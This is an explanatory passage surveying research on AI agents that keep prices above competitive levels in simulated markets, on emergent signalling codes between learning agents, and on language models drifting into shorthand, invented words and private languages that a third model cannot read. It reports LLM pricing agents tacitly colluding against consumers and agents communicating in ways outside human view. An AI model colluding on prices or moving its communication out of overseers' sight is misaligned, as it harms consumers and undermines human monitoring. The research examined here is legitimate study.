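Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They reset the market to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04, or 5% of a monopolist's markup. A plan to undercut lowered it by about the same amount. So plans to avoid price wars probably help keep prices up.

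There was also faint evidence of punishment. With the first instruction, when a rival's price was ten cents lower, a program's own price was about one cent lower in the next period. With the second, it was a fifth of a cent lower. These are correlations from ordinary play, not responses to a forced price cut, so they can't be compared closely with the Q-learning programs' 13%. Still, they are much weaker evidence than the Q-learning result that the high prices are a strategy.

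Results for newer models vary widely. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction. The average profit was 27.19, a gain of 43%. In *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, GPT-4o scored 0.71 for collusiveness and GPT-5 scored 0.04. The tests differed in design and in how much reasoning the model did, so the scores don't show a steady trend away from collusion.

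### Markets with different models

Two copies of GPT-4 might keep prices high because each responds as the other would. Experiments that pair different agents test this explanation, and their results depend on how the agents differ.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used an open model from DeepSeek to set prices. Two copies told to be patient charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when the researchers told one copy to care only about the current period, and to 7% when only one copy could see its rival's past prices. When a patient language model was paired with a Q-learning program that kept learning, the markup was 8% and their prices never settled. But when a larger language model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, and the markup was 21%, almost the same as between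 two copies.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of models that chose how much of each good to produce and could collude by dividing the market between them. Half of the runs without outside enforcement ended in severe collusion. According to Lee's summary of the study, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model.

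Lee tested more combinations, with four firms and cheap models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each row below averages 20 runs.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
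| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The negative figure for GPT does not mean fierce competition. Its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

The models did not need a common origin to keep prices high, since Gemini and Claude did better together than either did with copies of itself. DeepSeek's firms reached a gain of 87% in a market with Gemini's, compared with 24% among themselves. They charged six cents less than Gemini's firms and took the larger share of the profit. Each market was run only 20 times, and after allowing for the number of comparisons, most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance. The best-supported difference is the drop in the market with one of each model.

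These models probably had not learned to punish. In every run, every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly leveled off. After that, Gemini firms lowered their prices only 22% of the time when a rival had just undercut them, and Claude firms 18%. Lee concludes that Gemini raised prices by starting high and stopping high. By the strict definition this is hardly collusion, and it looks more like two existing tendencies, to start with a high price and to stop changing it after a while.

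The notes of the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents also included words such as "collude" in 21% to 34% of periods. Unlike the Q-learning programs, the language models had textbooks on collusion in their training data, so their high prices are weak evidence that they invented the strategy, even where those prices are good evidence of a problem for consumers.

### A new goal or a means to profit

The Q-learning programs fairly clearly found a new strategy for the goal their designers gave them, rather than a new goal. Their tables contain only estimates of profit. High prices also nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the memory or patience that made those prices profitable, as one would expect if high prices were a means to profit.

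Language models' goals are harder to determine, because nobody can read them off a table. Keppo and colleagues' agents priced competitively when both had instructions to care only about the present, which suggests that high prices served the stated goal. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect. Their agents still had instructions to make a profit, and may not have classified their own pricing as collusion, so the result doesn't establish that they had come to value collusion for itself.

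In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets in Lee's experiment, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. They had little way of knowing how much profit they were losing, because Lee never gave them the demand formula and they had stopped trying other prices. Keppo and colleagues found that their model came within 5% of the best price once it had such a formula, which makes ignorance a likelier explanation than a preference for stability over profit.

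## How agents build signals from nothing

The pricing programs could react only to prices, and a price affects profit even if it also serves as a signal. Other researchers give agents a separate channel for messages that have no meaning at first and carry no penalty for sending. If the agents start using these messages to coordinate, they have developed a code that nobody wrote for them, although the researchers provided the channel and a reason to use it.

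Philosophers asked how signals could first get their meanings long before anyone trained AI agents. In 1921 Bertrand Russell found it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. The elders would have needed a language to reach the agreement. In 1969 David Lewis replied with a theory of how people can share a convention without agreeing to it, and with a small game that researchers still use.

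### Lewis's signalling game

In the simplest version, the world is in state 1 or state 2. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state, and otherwise both lose. Two codes win every time, and the rules favour neither: A can stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse.

Intelligent players might reason their way to a code. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether much simpler learners could find one too. He was one of the mathematicians and philosophers behind a 2009 proof by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, whose players do nothing but draw balls from urns:

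1. The sender has an urn for each state. Each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B.
2. The receiver has an urn for each signal. Each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2.
3. In each round, the sender draws from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on the ball. The receiver draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball.
4. Both put their balls back. After a win, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn. After a loss, nothing changes.

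The two players always add balls together, so four numbers describe all the urns. For example, 2A is the number of A balls in the sender's urn for state 2, and also the number of 2 balls in the receiver's urn for signal A. A game might begin like this, with the chance of each draw in brackets:

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | 1A, 1B, 2A, 2B afterwards | Chance of winning the next round |
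|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A (1/2) | 2 (1/2) | Win | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 1 | A (1/2) | 2 (2/3) | Loss | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 1 | B (1/2) | 1 (1/2) | Win | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 2 | A (2/3) | 2 (2/3) | Win | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 58.7% |
| 5 | 1 | B (2/3) | 1 (2/3) | Win | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 62.5% |

The first win was luck, but it made the sender more likely to send A in state 2 and the receiver more likely to answer A with act 2. Each later win strengthened the same pairings. Once 1B and 2A have reached 99 and the other two numbers are still 1, the players win 98% of the time. If the first few wins had come from the opposite pairings, the same process would have established the opposite code.

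Argiento and colleagues proved that with two equally likely states, the share of wins approaches 100% with probability 1, and each of the two codes emerges half the time. An important step in the proof compares the products 1A × 2B and 1B × 2A. If they are equal, the sender is equally likely to send A in both states, so the signal carries no information. If they differ, further play tends to widen the gap (measured in shares of all the balls), so the players don't keep babbling. The products are already 1 and 9 after round five above.

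This small code meets all three criteria for novelty. The players had no data to copy, the reward favoured neither of the two possible codes, and a code could exist only between the two players. It is still a very modest invention, because the designers fixed the number of signals and made a shared code the only reliable way to win.

### Where learning stalls

The guarantee fails with more than two states. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, simulated 1,000 games of a million rounds each for several sizes of game. They counted a game as a failure if the players were winning less than 80% of the time at the end. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, three signals and three acts, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight.

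In a typical failure with three states, the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver has to guess after signal 1 and always performs act 3 after the other two. The players win every time in state 3 and half the time in the other states, or two thirds of the time overall. Neither player can improve the code alone. If the sender switches to a separate signal for each state, for example, the receiver still answers signal 2 with act 3, so the players always lose in state 2 and their overall winning rate drops to one half.

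In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved that for any number of states and signals, the players' expected payoff tends to rise until it levels off, but the players can end up with a code that has synonyms and ambiguous signals. The researchers point out that most human languages have the same flaws.

Even in the smallest game, agents have more trouble developing a code when the states are not equally likely. If state 1 comes up nine times in ten, a receiver who ignores the signal and always performs act 1 wins 90% of the time, so there is little pressure to develop a code.

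Forgetting helps because old partial successes keep the players stuck. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after a win and removed one after a loss, the share of eight-state games that came close to a perfect code rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. How often a code emerges therefore depends a good deal on the learning rule, as it did for collusion between pricing programs.

Standard learners also have trouble with signals made of several parts. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes a game in which one sender's signal separates dresses from suits and another's separates red clothes from blue ones. Together the signals pick out one of four outfits, much as a noun and an adjective would. The standard receiver has a separate urn for every combination, so what it learns about "red" with "dress" does not carry over to "red" with "suit". If one part of the message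 goes missing, the receiver gets no information from the other. Freeborn fixes this by letting the receiver learn from each part separately. People do this readily in similar experiments, so the standard learners lack something that human learners have.

### Two ways to train a channel

Urn models can't process pictures or long histories, so later researchers used neural networks. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two training methods.

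In the first approach, a message is just another action, and the sender learns from reward alone which messages work. Learning this way is hard because a good message fails if the receiver misreads it, and the sender can't tell that failure from one caused by a bad message.

The second method gives the sender far more information. During training, the message *m* is a real number, and the sender's output feeds directly into the receiver's network. If *L* is the receiver's error and *w* is one of the sender's weights, the learning algorithm can calculate

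∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂w.

The first factor, ∂L/∂m, is how much the receiver's error would change if the message were slightly larger, and the second is how much the weight affects the message. If ∂L/∂m is −2, a slightly larger number would have reduced the receiver's error, so the algorithm adjusts the sender's weights to produce one. After training, the agents go back to a coarser channel. According to *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the message becomes 1 if the number is above zero and 0 otherwise.

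During this training, the two agents are effectively one large network with a narrow link in the middle, and the same error corrects both halves, so their training is hardly separate. Information passes between them much as it passes between layers in an ordinary network. Two rival companies could train their agents this way only if they connected them and used one agent's errors to adjust the other's weights.

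Agents that learn from reward alone aren't always separate either. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that Foerster and colleagues also proposed a practical version of the first method in which all agents use one network. An earlier paper, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), tested agents on a puzzle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time and can leave messages only by setting a light switch. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been there. Sharing weights was key to the agents' performance, which makes sense because the same network sets the switch and reads it.

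### Codes that work without resembling language

In 2017 Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni trained neural networks to play a referential game with photographs. The sender saw two pictures, one marked as the target, and sent a single symbol. The receiver saw the same two pictures without the mark and had to pick the target. The agents became very good at this, and their symbols partly matched broad categories of object, such as animals or furniture, though that match alone doesn't show that the agents had invented words for those categories.

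A year later Bouchacourt and Baroni showed why that was premature. They found that agents trained on photographs could also communicate about images of random noise, which contain no objects to name. The symbols probably referred to low-level features that happened to differ between the two images. The agents had developed a working code, but the observers had supplied the idea that it was about objects, much as the artefact view would suggest.

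Also in 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel reported something closer to language. Their agents moved around a simulated world with private goals, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark. They developed separate symbols for agents, actions and places and combined them. But the reward also encouraged agents to reuse a small vocabulary. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (2025), Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues add that the agents all ran on one network and that gradients could flow through the simulated world.

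Kottur and colleagues tested how much such limits matter. Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent could see an object, and the other had to find out two of its properties by asking questions. They exchanged two questions and two answers in symbols with no fixed meaning. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

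With 64 symbols each, the agents reached perfect accuracy on the objects they had trained on. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols together to identify the whole object. New objects had no assigned code, and the agents got both of their properties right only 25.6% of the time.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough to name each of the three properties and each property's four values. The agents still did not develop a word-like code. The meaning of the second answer depended on the first, so no symbol had a constant meaning. A word-like code emerged only after the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between questions. One question symbol then meant "colour", another "shape" and the third "style", and accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%.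 In every setup, the agents' code had worked perfectly on the training objects, so reward alone did not favour a word-like one.

### Measuring structure

Researchers often measure whether a code is word-like with topographic similarity. It captures the idea that similar things should have similar names, and one calculates it as follows:

1. For every pair of items, count how many properties differ.
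2. For every pair of messages, count how many symbols differ.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists, that is, the correlation between their ranks.

Take four items and two possible codes:

| Item | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ab |
| Blue square | bb | ba |

Four items make six pairs. In the order red circle with red square, red circle with blue circle, red circle with blue square, red square with blue circle, red square with blue square, and blue circle with blue square, the differences are:

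- items: 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1
- code 1: 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1
- code 2: 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2

Code 1 matches the items exactly and scores 1, while Code 2 scores −0.5. A receiver who has learned either code will identify every item, so the score does not measure how well a code works on familiar items.

In a world this small, chance can also produce a perfect score. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four items. Eight score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, so a third of arbitrary codes would look perfectly structured. Researchers need many more items, or many training runs, before a high score is good evidence of structure.

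Agents can also generalise without a clearly structured code. In 2020 Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation between how word-like a code was and how well agents used it for new combinations of properties. Agents trained on enough varied items could handle new ones even when their codes looked messy by the usual measures. However, new agents learned structured codes more easily. Kottur and colleagues' results suggest that structure does help generalisation, but their world was very small and they compared only a few settings.

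Chaabouni and colleagues had already found another difference from human language in 2019. People tend to use short words for common things, but the neural agents used longer messages for common things than for rare ones. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart and took the sender no extra effort. When the researchers added a penalty for length, similar to the effort people spend on talking, the codes became more efficient.

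### Whether the listener reacts

Researchers often analyse these codes by looking only at the messages. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, group messages by a property of the picture and look for symbols that stay constant within a group. If every message about a circle has the same symbol in third place, and other messages don't, that symbol may mean "circle". This saves a lot of manual work, but such a pattern is evidence only of positive signalling, since the receiver may still ignore the messages.

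To test for positive listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. The researcher holds the situation fixed, forces each possible message in turn, and records how the listener's choice changes:

influence = Σ p(m) Σ π(a | o, m) log₂ [π(a | o, m) / π̄(a | o)]

Here p(*m*) is how often the sender uses message *m*, π is the listener's policy, and π̄ is the average of that policy over all messages. Suppose two messages are equally common, and the listener goes left 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. The influence is 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. If the listener goes left 60% of the time after both, the influence is zero, no matter how closely the messages match what the sender sees.

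When Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games with random payoffs, the agents' messages often predicted their own next moves but had almost no influence on the other player. This is probably because the same network produces both an agent's message and its move, so the message can contain information about the move even if the other player doesn't use it.

The measure can also miss delayed influence. A listener might not act on a message until ten steps later, and a test of only the next action would record no influence.

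### When the players want different things

In the games described so far, the players win or lose together. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, don't bind the sender and can't be checked. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can convey some information even when interests conflict and the sender says whatever suits it.

In the standard example, the sender knows a number *t*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to *t*, but the sender wants *t* + *b*, like an adviser who always favours spending a bit more than the client would like. Exact reports of *t* don't work, because the sender would exaggerate and the receiver would stop believing it. But a vaguer code can work. If *b* = 0.1, the sender can say "low" when *t* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver answers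 with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At *t* = 0.3 the sender wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers "low" when *t* is lower and "high" when *t* is higher, so it never gains by lying.

In general, the boundary lies at ½ − 2*b*. As the bias *b* grows, "low" covers a smaller range, and once *b* reaches 0.25 the sender can convey nothing. A smaller bias allows more words, with three possible when *b* is below 1/12.

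These are results about equilibrium, and learners need not reach one. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, describe a game in which the receiver wants to match the state and the sender always prefers the high act:

| State | Receiver acts high | Receiver acts low |
|---|---|---|
| High (40% of the time) | Both get 1 | Both get 0 |
| Low (60% of the time) | Sender gets 1, receiver 0 | Sender gets 0.8, receiver 1 |

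With useless signals, the receiver always acts low, and the sender's average payoff is 0.48. Honest signals would raise this to 0.88, but the sender could then cheat by always sending the signal for "high", and get 1. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. Yet in a small simulated population, where players tend to copy successful strategies and rarely try new ones, perfect signalling prevails 57% of the time. Moving from useless to honest signals gains the sender 0.40, while moving from honesty to cheating gains only 0.12, so the population makes the first move more readily than the second. The effect fades as the population grows.

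Neural agents have had trouble learning to use non-binding messages when their goals differ. In 2018, Cao and colleagues had pairs of agents divide a set of items that each agent valued differently. The agents could make formal offers, which became binding if the partner accepted, and could also exchange non-binding symbols. Selfish agents learned to bargain through the offers but made no effective use of the symbols. When the researchers rewarded each agent for the pair's total score, the agents used the symbols and reached better deals. Selfish agents could in theory also have gained from some honest communication, because they valued the items differently. Part of their failure may therefore come from the learning method rather than the conflict.

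The agents that cooperated did so because the researchers had changed their reward. Talking to each other did not give the selfish agents the goal of benefiting the pair.

### Agents with no shared weights or gradients

Many of these neural codes came from agents that shared a network or passed gradients to one another. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained agents that did neither. Each agent had its own weights, started from its own random values, and learned only from its own experience, though all had the same architecture and learning algorithm.

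Two agents moved around a five-by-five grid with two items that had different scores. Each agent saw only the squares next to it, learned the score of just one item, and couldn't see its partner. At each step it could send one of four symbols. Both agents had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, and they earned more for doing it quickly. The researchers tested them on scores that had not come up in training. In the table, similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike the agents' messages are in the same situation.

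| Training | Success with training partners | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, with each other only | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, with each other and with their own copies | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents, with each other only | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The first row shows the reverse of what happened in Hanabi, where agents did well with their copies and badly with anyone else. Here each agent had learned to send one code and understand its partner's, as if one spoke only French, the other spoke only German, and each understood only the other's language. Two copies of the same agent couldn't understand each other, despite having identical weights, because the agent had never had to understand its own messages.

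Adding a third agent largely solves the problem. Each agent then has to understand both of the others, which is easier if those two speak alike. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that two agents do worse together the further the speaker's code is from the one the listener knows.

The messages also seem to have helped the agents succeed. In a hard version of the task, where both items had high scores, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Agents trained without messages succeeded 40% of the time, or 60% if they could see each other and pick up hints from their partner's movements. This compares agents with different training, whereas Lowe and colleagues' test changes a single message, but such a large gap would be unlikely if the agents had ignored the messages.

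In a second game, the agents had to collect two items in the order in which they had appeared, and could exchange messages only when on neighbouring squares. The researchers could use the messages to work out, better than chance, when and where an item had appeared, so the agents were sending information about past events that their partner might not have seen. They began to master this game only after about a billion steps of practice.

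The title's claim about grammar is harder to support. It is based on topographic similarity, which rose as groups grew and then levelled off. The highest score came from a pair of agents that had also trained with their own copies, and the researchers warn that such a code may suit only that pair.

They also arranged fifteen agents in a ring, where each trained only with its two neighbours and a copy of itself. Neighbours developed similar codes. Similarity and success at communicating fell gradually with distance around the ring, much as dialects change along a chain of villages. Agents that had never trained together could still partly understand each other, because the agents between them had passed the code along.

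## When language models depart from ordinary language

Unlike the agents that built signals from meaningless symbols, language models begin with English and can usually make themselves understood from the first message. Their messages to each other still sometimes stop looking like English, and the best-known case is one of the most misreported.

### Facebook's negotiation bots

In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that bargain in English. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value for each player, and neither could see the other's values. A player could earn at most 10 points, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree.

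The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. It wrote passable English but gave in too easily, because it had learned how negotiators sound rather than how to win. So they had it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it based on the points it earned.

When both copies learned from these games, their messages drifted away from English. One message later quoted in the press included the words "balls have zero to me to me to me to me". The reward depended only on how the bots divided the items, so nothing encouraged them to keep writing sentences a person could follow. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the result to shorthand, in which a speaker might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

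Batra's comparison explains how such a code could work, but a transcript can't show whether this one did. To find out, someone would have to change the number of repetitions and see whether the partner's offer changed, as in Lowe and colleagues' test for listening. Small language models often repeat themselves for no reason, so some of the strange text may have been meaningless.

The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one copy learn, froze the other as it was after imitating people, and mixed in further training on the human dialogues. The learner still became a tougher negotiator. It sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could later concede it. Nobody had programmed this trick, but people use it too, and some may have used it in the dialogues the bot had imitated.

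The paper described both the drift and the remedy in June 2017. Weeks later, headlines said that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language, and some added that the researchers had panicked. Batra objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. The bots still had the same goal, which was to earn points for books, hats and balls.

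### Why training for success changes the wording

Researchers call this language drift, a gradual departure from ordinary language when they train or prompt models to succeed at a task. A common remedy in post-training is a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the original model. Let π₀(*m*) be the probability that the original model writes message *m*, and *R*(*m*) the average reward for that message. The training then maximises

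average of *R*(*m*) − β × average of log[π(*m*)/π₀(*m*)],

where β sets how strong the penalty is. The policy that does best makes π(*m*) proportional to π₀(*m*) × e^(*R*(*m*)/β).

Suppose a bot can ask for three balls in ordinary English or by writing "balls balls balls". The original model writes the odd version once in a thousand times, and the odd version earns one point more on average. With the best policy, the bot will write it this often:

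- β = 1: 0.3% of the time
- β = 0.2: 12.9%
- β = 0.1: 95.7%
- no penalty: always

A small advantage is therefore enough to displace English if the penalty is weak. The advantage also depends on the partner. A frozen partner that has only seen English will probably misread "balls balls balls", so writing it earns less reward. A partner that is also learning can learn to interpret it, which raises the reward for writing it again. This would explain why freezing one of Facebook's bots helped so much.

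Sentences can also stay fluent while their meaning drifts. In 2019 Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela trained one network to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German, with a reward that depended on the German. The English in the middle got worse. A penalty for unnatural English kept the sentences fluent, but the researchers got better results when they also required the English to match a picture of the scene. So checking only whether two agents write good English may miss part of the drift.

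A finished chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, so any departure from ordinary language there has to come from its instructions, the messages so far and the habits it learned in training.

### Four kinds of departure

Reports of "secret languages" often group together things that vary considerably in how hard they are to read. Some of the clearest examples come from *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), in which models described pictures to each other. In one example of jargon, an agent in a simulated town wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands", quoted in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026).

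| Departure | Example | Meaning | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | "Hum", "Out" | Human, outdoors | Usually just the context |
| Jargon | "Cold hands" | Independent reviewers | A short glossary |
| Code over known words | "The" five times | Five copies of an item | The key, since the usual meaning is no help |
| New grammar | "dia fep qua mak qua" | A flag divided diagonally into yellow and green | The vocabulary and the rules for combining it |

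Batra offers the code as an illustration. Carmeli and colleagues report a milder case in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the Swiss flag "Redcross" because the flag has a red background and a cross. A copy of the model with GPT-4o's dictionary chose the right flag, but a copy without it looked for a red cross and chose the wrong one.

A new grammar is the most interesting of these because it lets agents say things they have never said before. In the last example, from the Chinese model Qwen2-VL, "dia" gives the arrangement and "fep" and "mak" are colours. Someone who knows the word for red can reuse it to describe a red and green flag, without agreeing on a new word for the whole flag. Knowing jargon such as "cold hands" doesn't help anyone guess the next phrase.

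Most real messages mix shortened English words with arbitrary names. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, described a baseball picture as "Hum-Neb-Act-Hit-Out-Vel-Kri". Four of the parts shorten English words, but "Neb", "Vel" and "Kri" are arbitrary names for green, black and white.

Shortening alone is also normal among people. In a 1986 experiment, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people describe the same abstract figures several times. The description of one figure began as a long account of a person ice skating with both arms out in front, and within a few rounds it was just "the ice skater". An outsider who heard only the last round would have had some trouble picking the figure.

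### What happens to a made-up vocabulary

Researchers can also start with an invented language and watch how its users change it. A language with one word for everything would be very easy to learn, but its users couldn't tell each other which thing they meant.

In experiments with people, the linguist Simon Kirby and colleagues found that made-up languages become easier to learn as one person passes them to the next. If nothing penalises ambiguity, the languages tend to end up with a few words that each cover many things. If people also have to tell the items apart, the languages tend to develop reusable parts, which are a fairly good compromise between being easy to learn and distinguishing the items.

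Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried a similar experiment with language models in 2024. The models learned languages whose names had no structure, then used them in a referential game. The names acquired some structure, and pairs of models communicated successfully. Passing a language through several generations of learners made it easier to learn, as it does with people. But some vocabularies degenerated in a way that human ones do not.

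In 2025 the same group compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. According to Carmeli and colleagues, all three developed a usable vocabulary, and the mixed pairs' conventions were closer to human ones than the model pairs' were. A human partner therefore seems to keep a model's language closer to human usage, much as the frozen copy did for Facebook's bot.

Kouwenhoven's team supplied the first words, so these experiments can test how models reshape a language but not whether they would start one. Some of the structure may also come from what the models learned from human languages, nearly all of which build words and sentences from reusable parts.

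### New words that nobody requested

Carmeli and colleagues looked for invented language without supplying any words. In their referential game, both players saw the same ten pictures in different orders, and random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The pictures were real and made-up flags, everyday photographs, or computer-generated scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders. Each result covers 300 rounds.

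In one condition, the sender used natural language, and the researchers limited only the length of its messages. The table gives the share of invented words when the limit was one word, followed by the receiver's accuracy.

| Model | Flags | Photographs | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% new, 78% right | 14% new, 91% right | 64% new, 50% right |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% new, 67% right | 5% new, 79% right | 0% new, 54% right |
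| Qwen2-VL | 0% new, 70% right | 0% new, 82% right | 0% new, 51% right |
| Pixtral | 75% new, 9% right | 62% new, 14% right | 55% new, 11% right |

GPT-4o's new words included "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" for photographs, "blorple" for a flag and "Zylo" for a generated scene. Its invented words for flags led to the right answer at least 52% of the time. They appeared in 46% of its messages about flags, and its overall accuracy on flags was 78%. Even if the other 54% of messages all succeeded, the remaining 24 points of accuracy must have come from messages with invented words.

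But inventing words did not obviously help the models communicate, so the number of new words is a poor measure of communication. Qwen2-VL never made up a word but did about as well as GPT-4o on the generated scenes, where GPT-4o made up the most words. Pixtral, a small model from Mistral, invented more words than GPT-4o in two of the three sets, but its receiver did no better than chance.

When the limit rose to two words, GPT-4o and Maverick almost stopped inventing words, so the one-word limit seems to have caused most of the inventions. An English speaker who had to fit two words into one would probably also produce compounds such as "Surfdog".

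Some of the other descriptions are harder to explain. With up to 1,000 words allowed, GPT-4o described one flag in mock Latin ("quadrocoloro, rectangulato, quadrisectato"). Pixtral, with five words allowed, wrote "zibu kuku yaya bibi". Models don't usually respond this way to a plain request for a description, so something in the prompts may have encouraged playful answers. That possibility weakens the case that the one-word inventions were entirely spontaneous, but it doesn't explain why they became much rarer when the limit was slightly looser.

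### Codes that the researchers requested

In the other two conditions, Carmeli and colleagues told some senders to invent a concise language for the ten pictures, and others to invent a private one that a third model would not be able to read.

With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o pairs identified 89% of flags using the concise language, compared with 79% using ordinary English. The concise language also gave better results on photographs, but not consistently on the generated scenes, where one picture contains several objects. A receiver that had not been told about the new language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the generated scenes.

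Much of this language was a list of labels. GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries for ten pictures, so most entries named a whole picture, like the codes that Kottur and colleagues' agents developed before the researchers cut their vocabulary. GPT-4o occasionally built on earlier words. It defined "zorp" as a matte cylinder and "plok" as a small cube, then used "snarp" for one close to the other. But "snarp" isn't formed from either word, so a reader who knows both still can't work out what it means.

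*When LLMs Develop Languages*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used requested languages for reasoning. Models often solve a hard problem by first writing a long explanation, which costs time and money. The method has three steps:

1. Several language models invent compact systems of symbols, with no need for people to be able to read them.
2. The system tests each one on problems and keeps those that lead to correct answers with less text.
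3. For each new problem, another language model picks one system, combines several, or allows more steps if the problem is hard.

Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary written reasoning, while the models used about a sixth to a third as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time).

This is good evidence that models can work in compressed notation, but weak evidence that they adopt it on their own, because the researchers asked for the notation and selected the shortest versions that worked. The result also suggests that a second agent isn't essential, since a single model can benefit from a shorter way of writing out its own reasoning, as mathematicians have for centuries.

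*Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that most of the languages that agents proposed recombine human material. Carmeli and colleagues' examples fit this pattern. "Tribar" and "Snowswoop" are English compounds, the mock Latin draws on both Latin and English, and even "dax", Qwen2-VL's word for red, is a nonsense word that psychologists have long used in experiments on how children learn words.

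### A rescue against the clock

The best evidence of a language that nobody requested comes from *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a platform where language models work on a task together over many rounds. In its main scenario, a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger who is with the alien but knows nothing about its anatomy, and the other plays a doctor who knows the treatments but can't see the alien.

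Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, explains how the scenario encourages short messages. The stranger has to report the Veyru's symptoms, the doctor replies with instructions, and the stranger reports how the alien responds. The alien gets worse if they take too long. A pair that finds a quicker way to name a symptom can reuse it in later rescues.

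The agents started in plain English. According to *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the research, one instruction began as a full sentence and became "@D8fB" several rounds later, and the other agent still understood and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode anything, and they had no reason to hide their messages.

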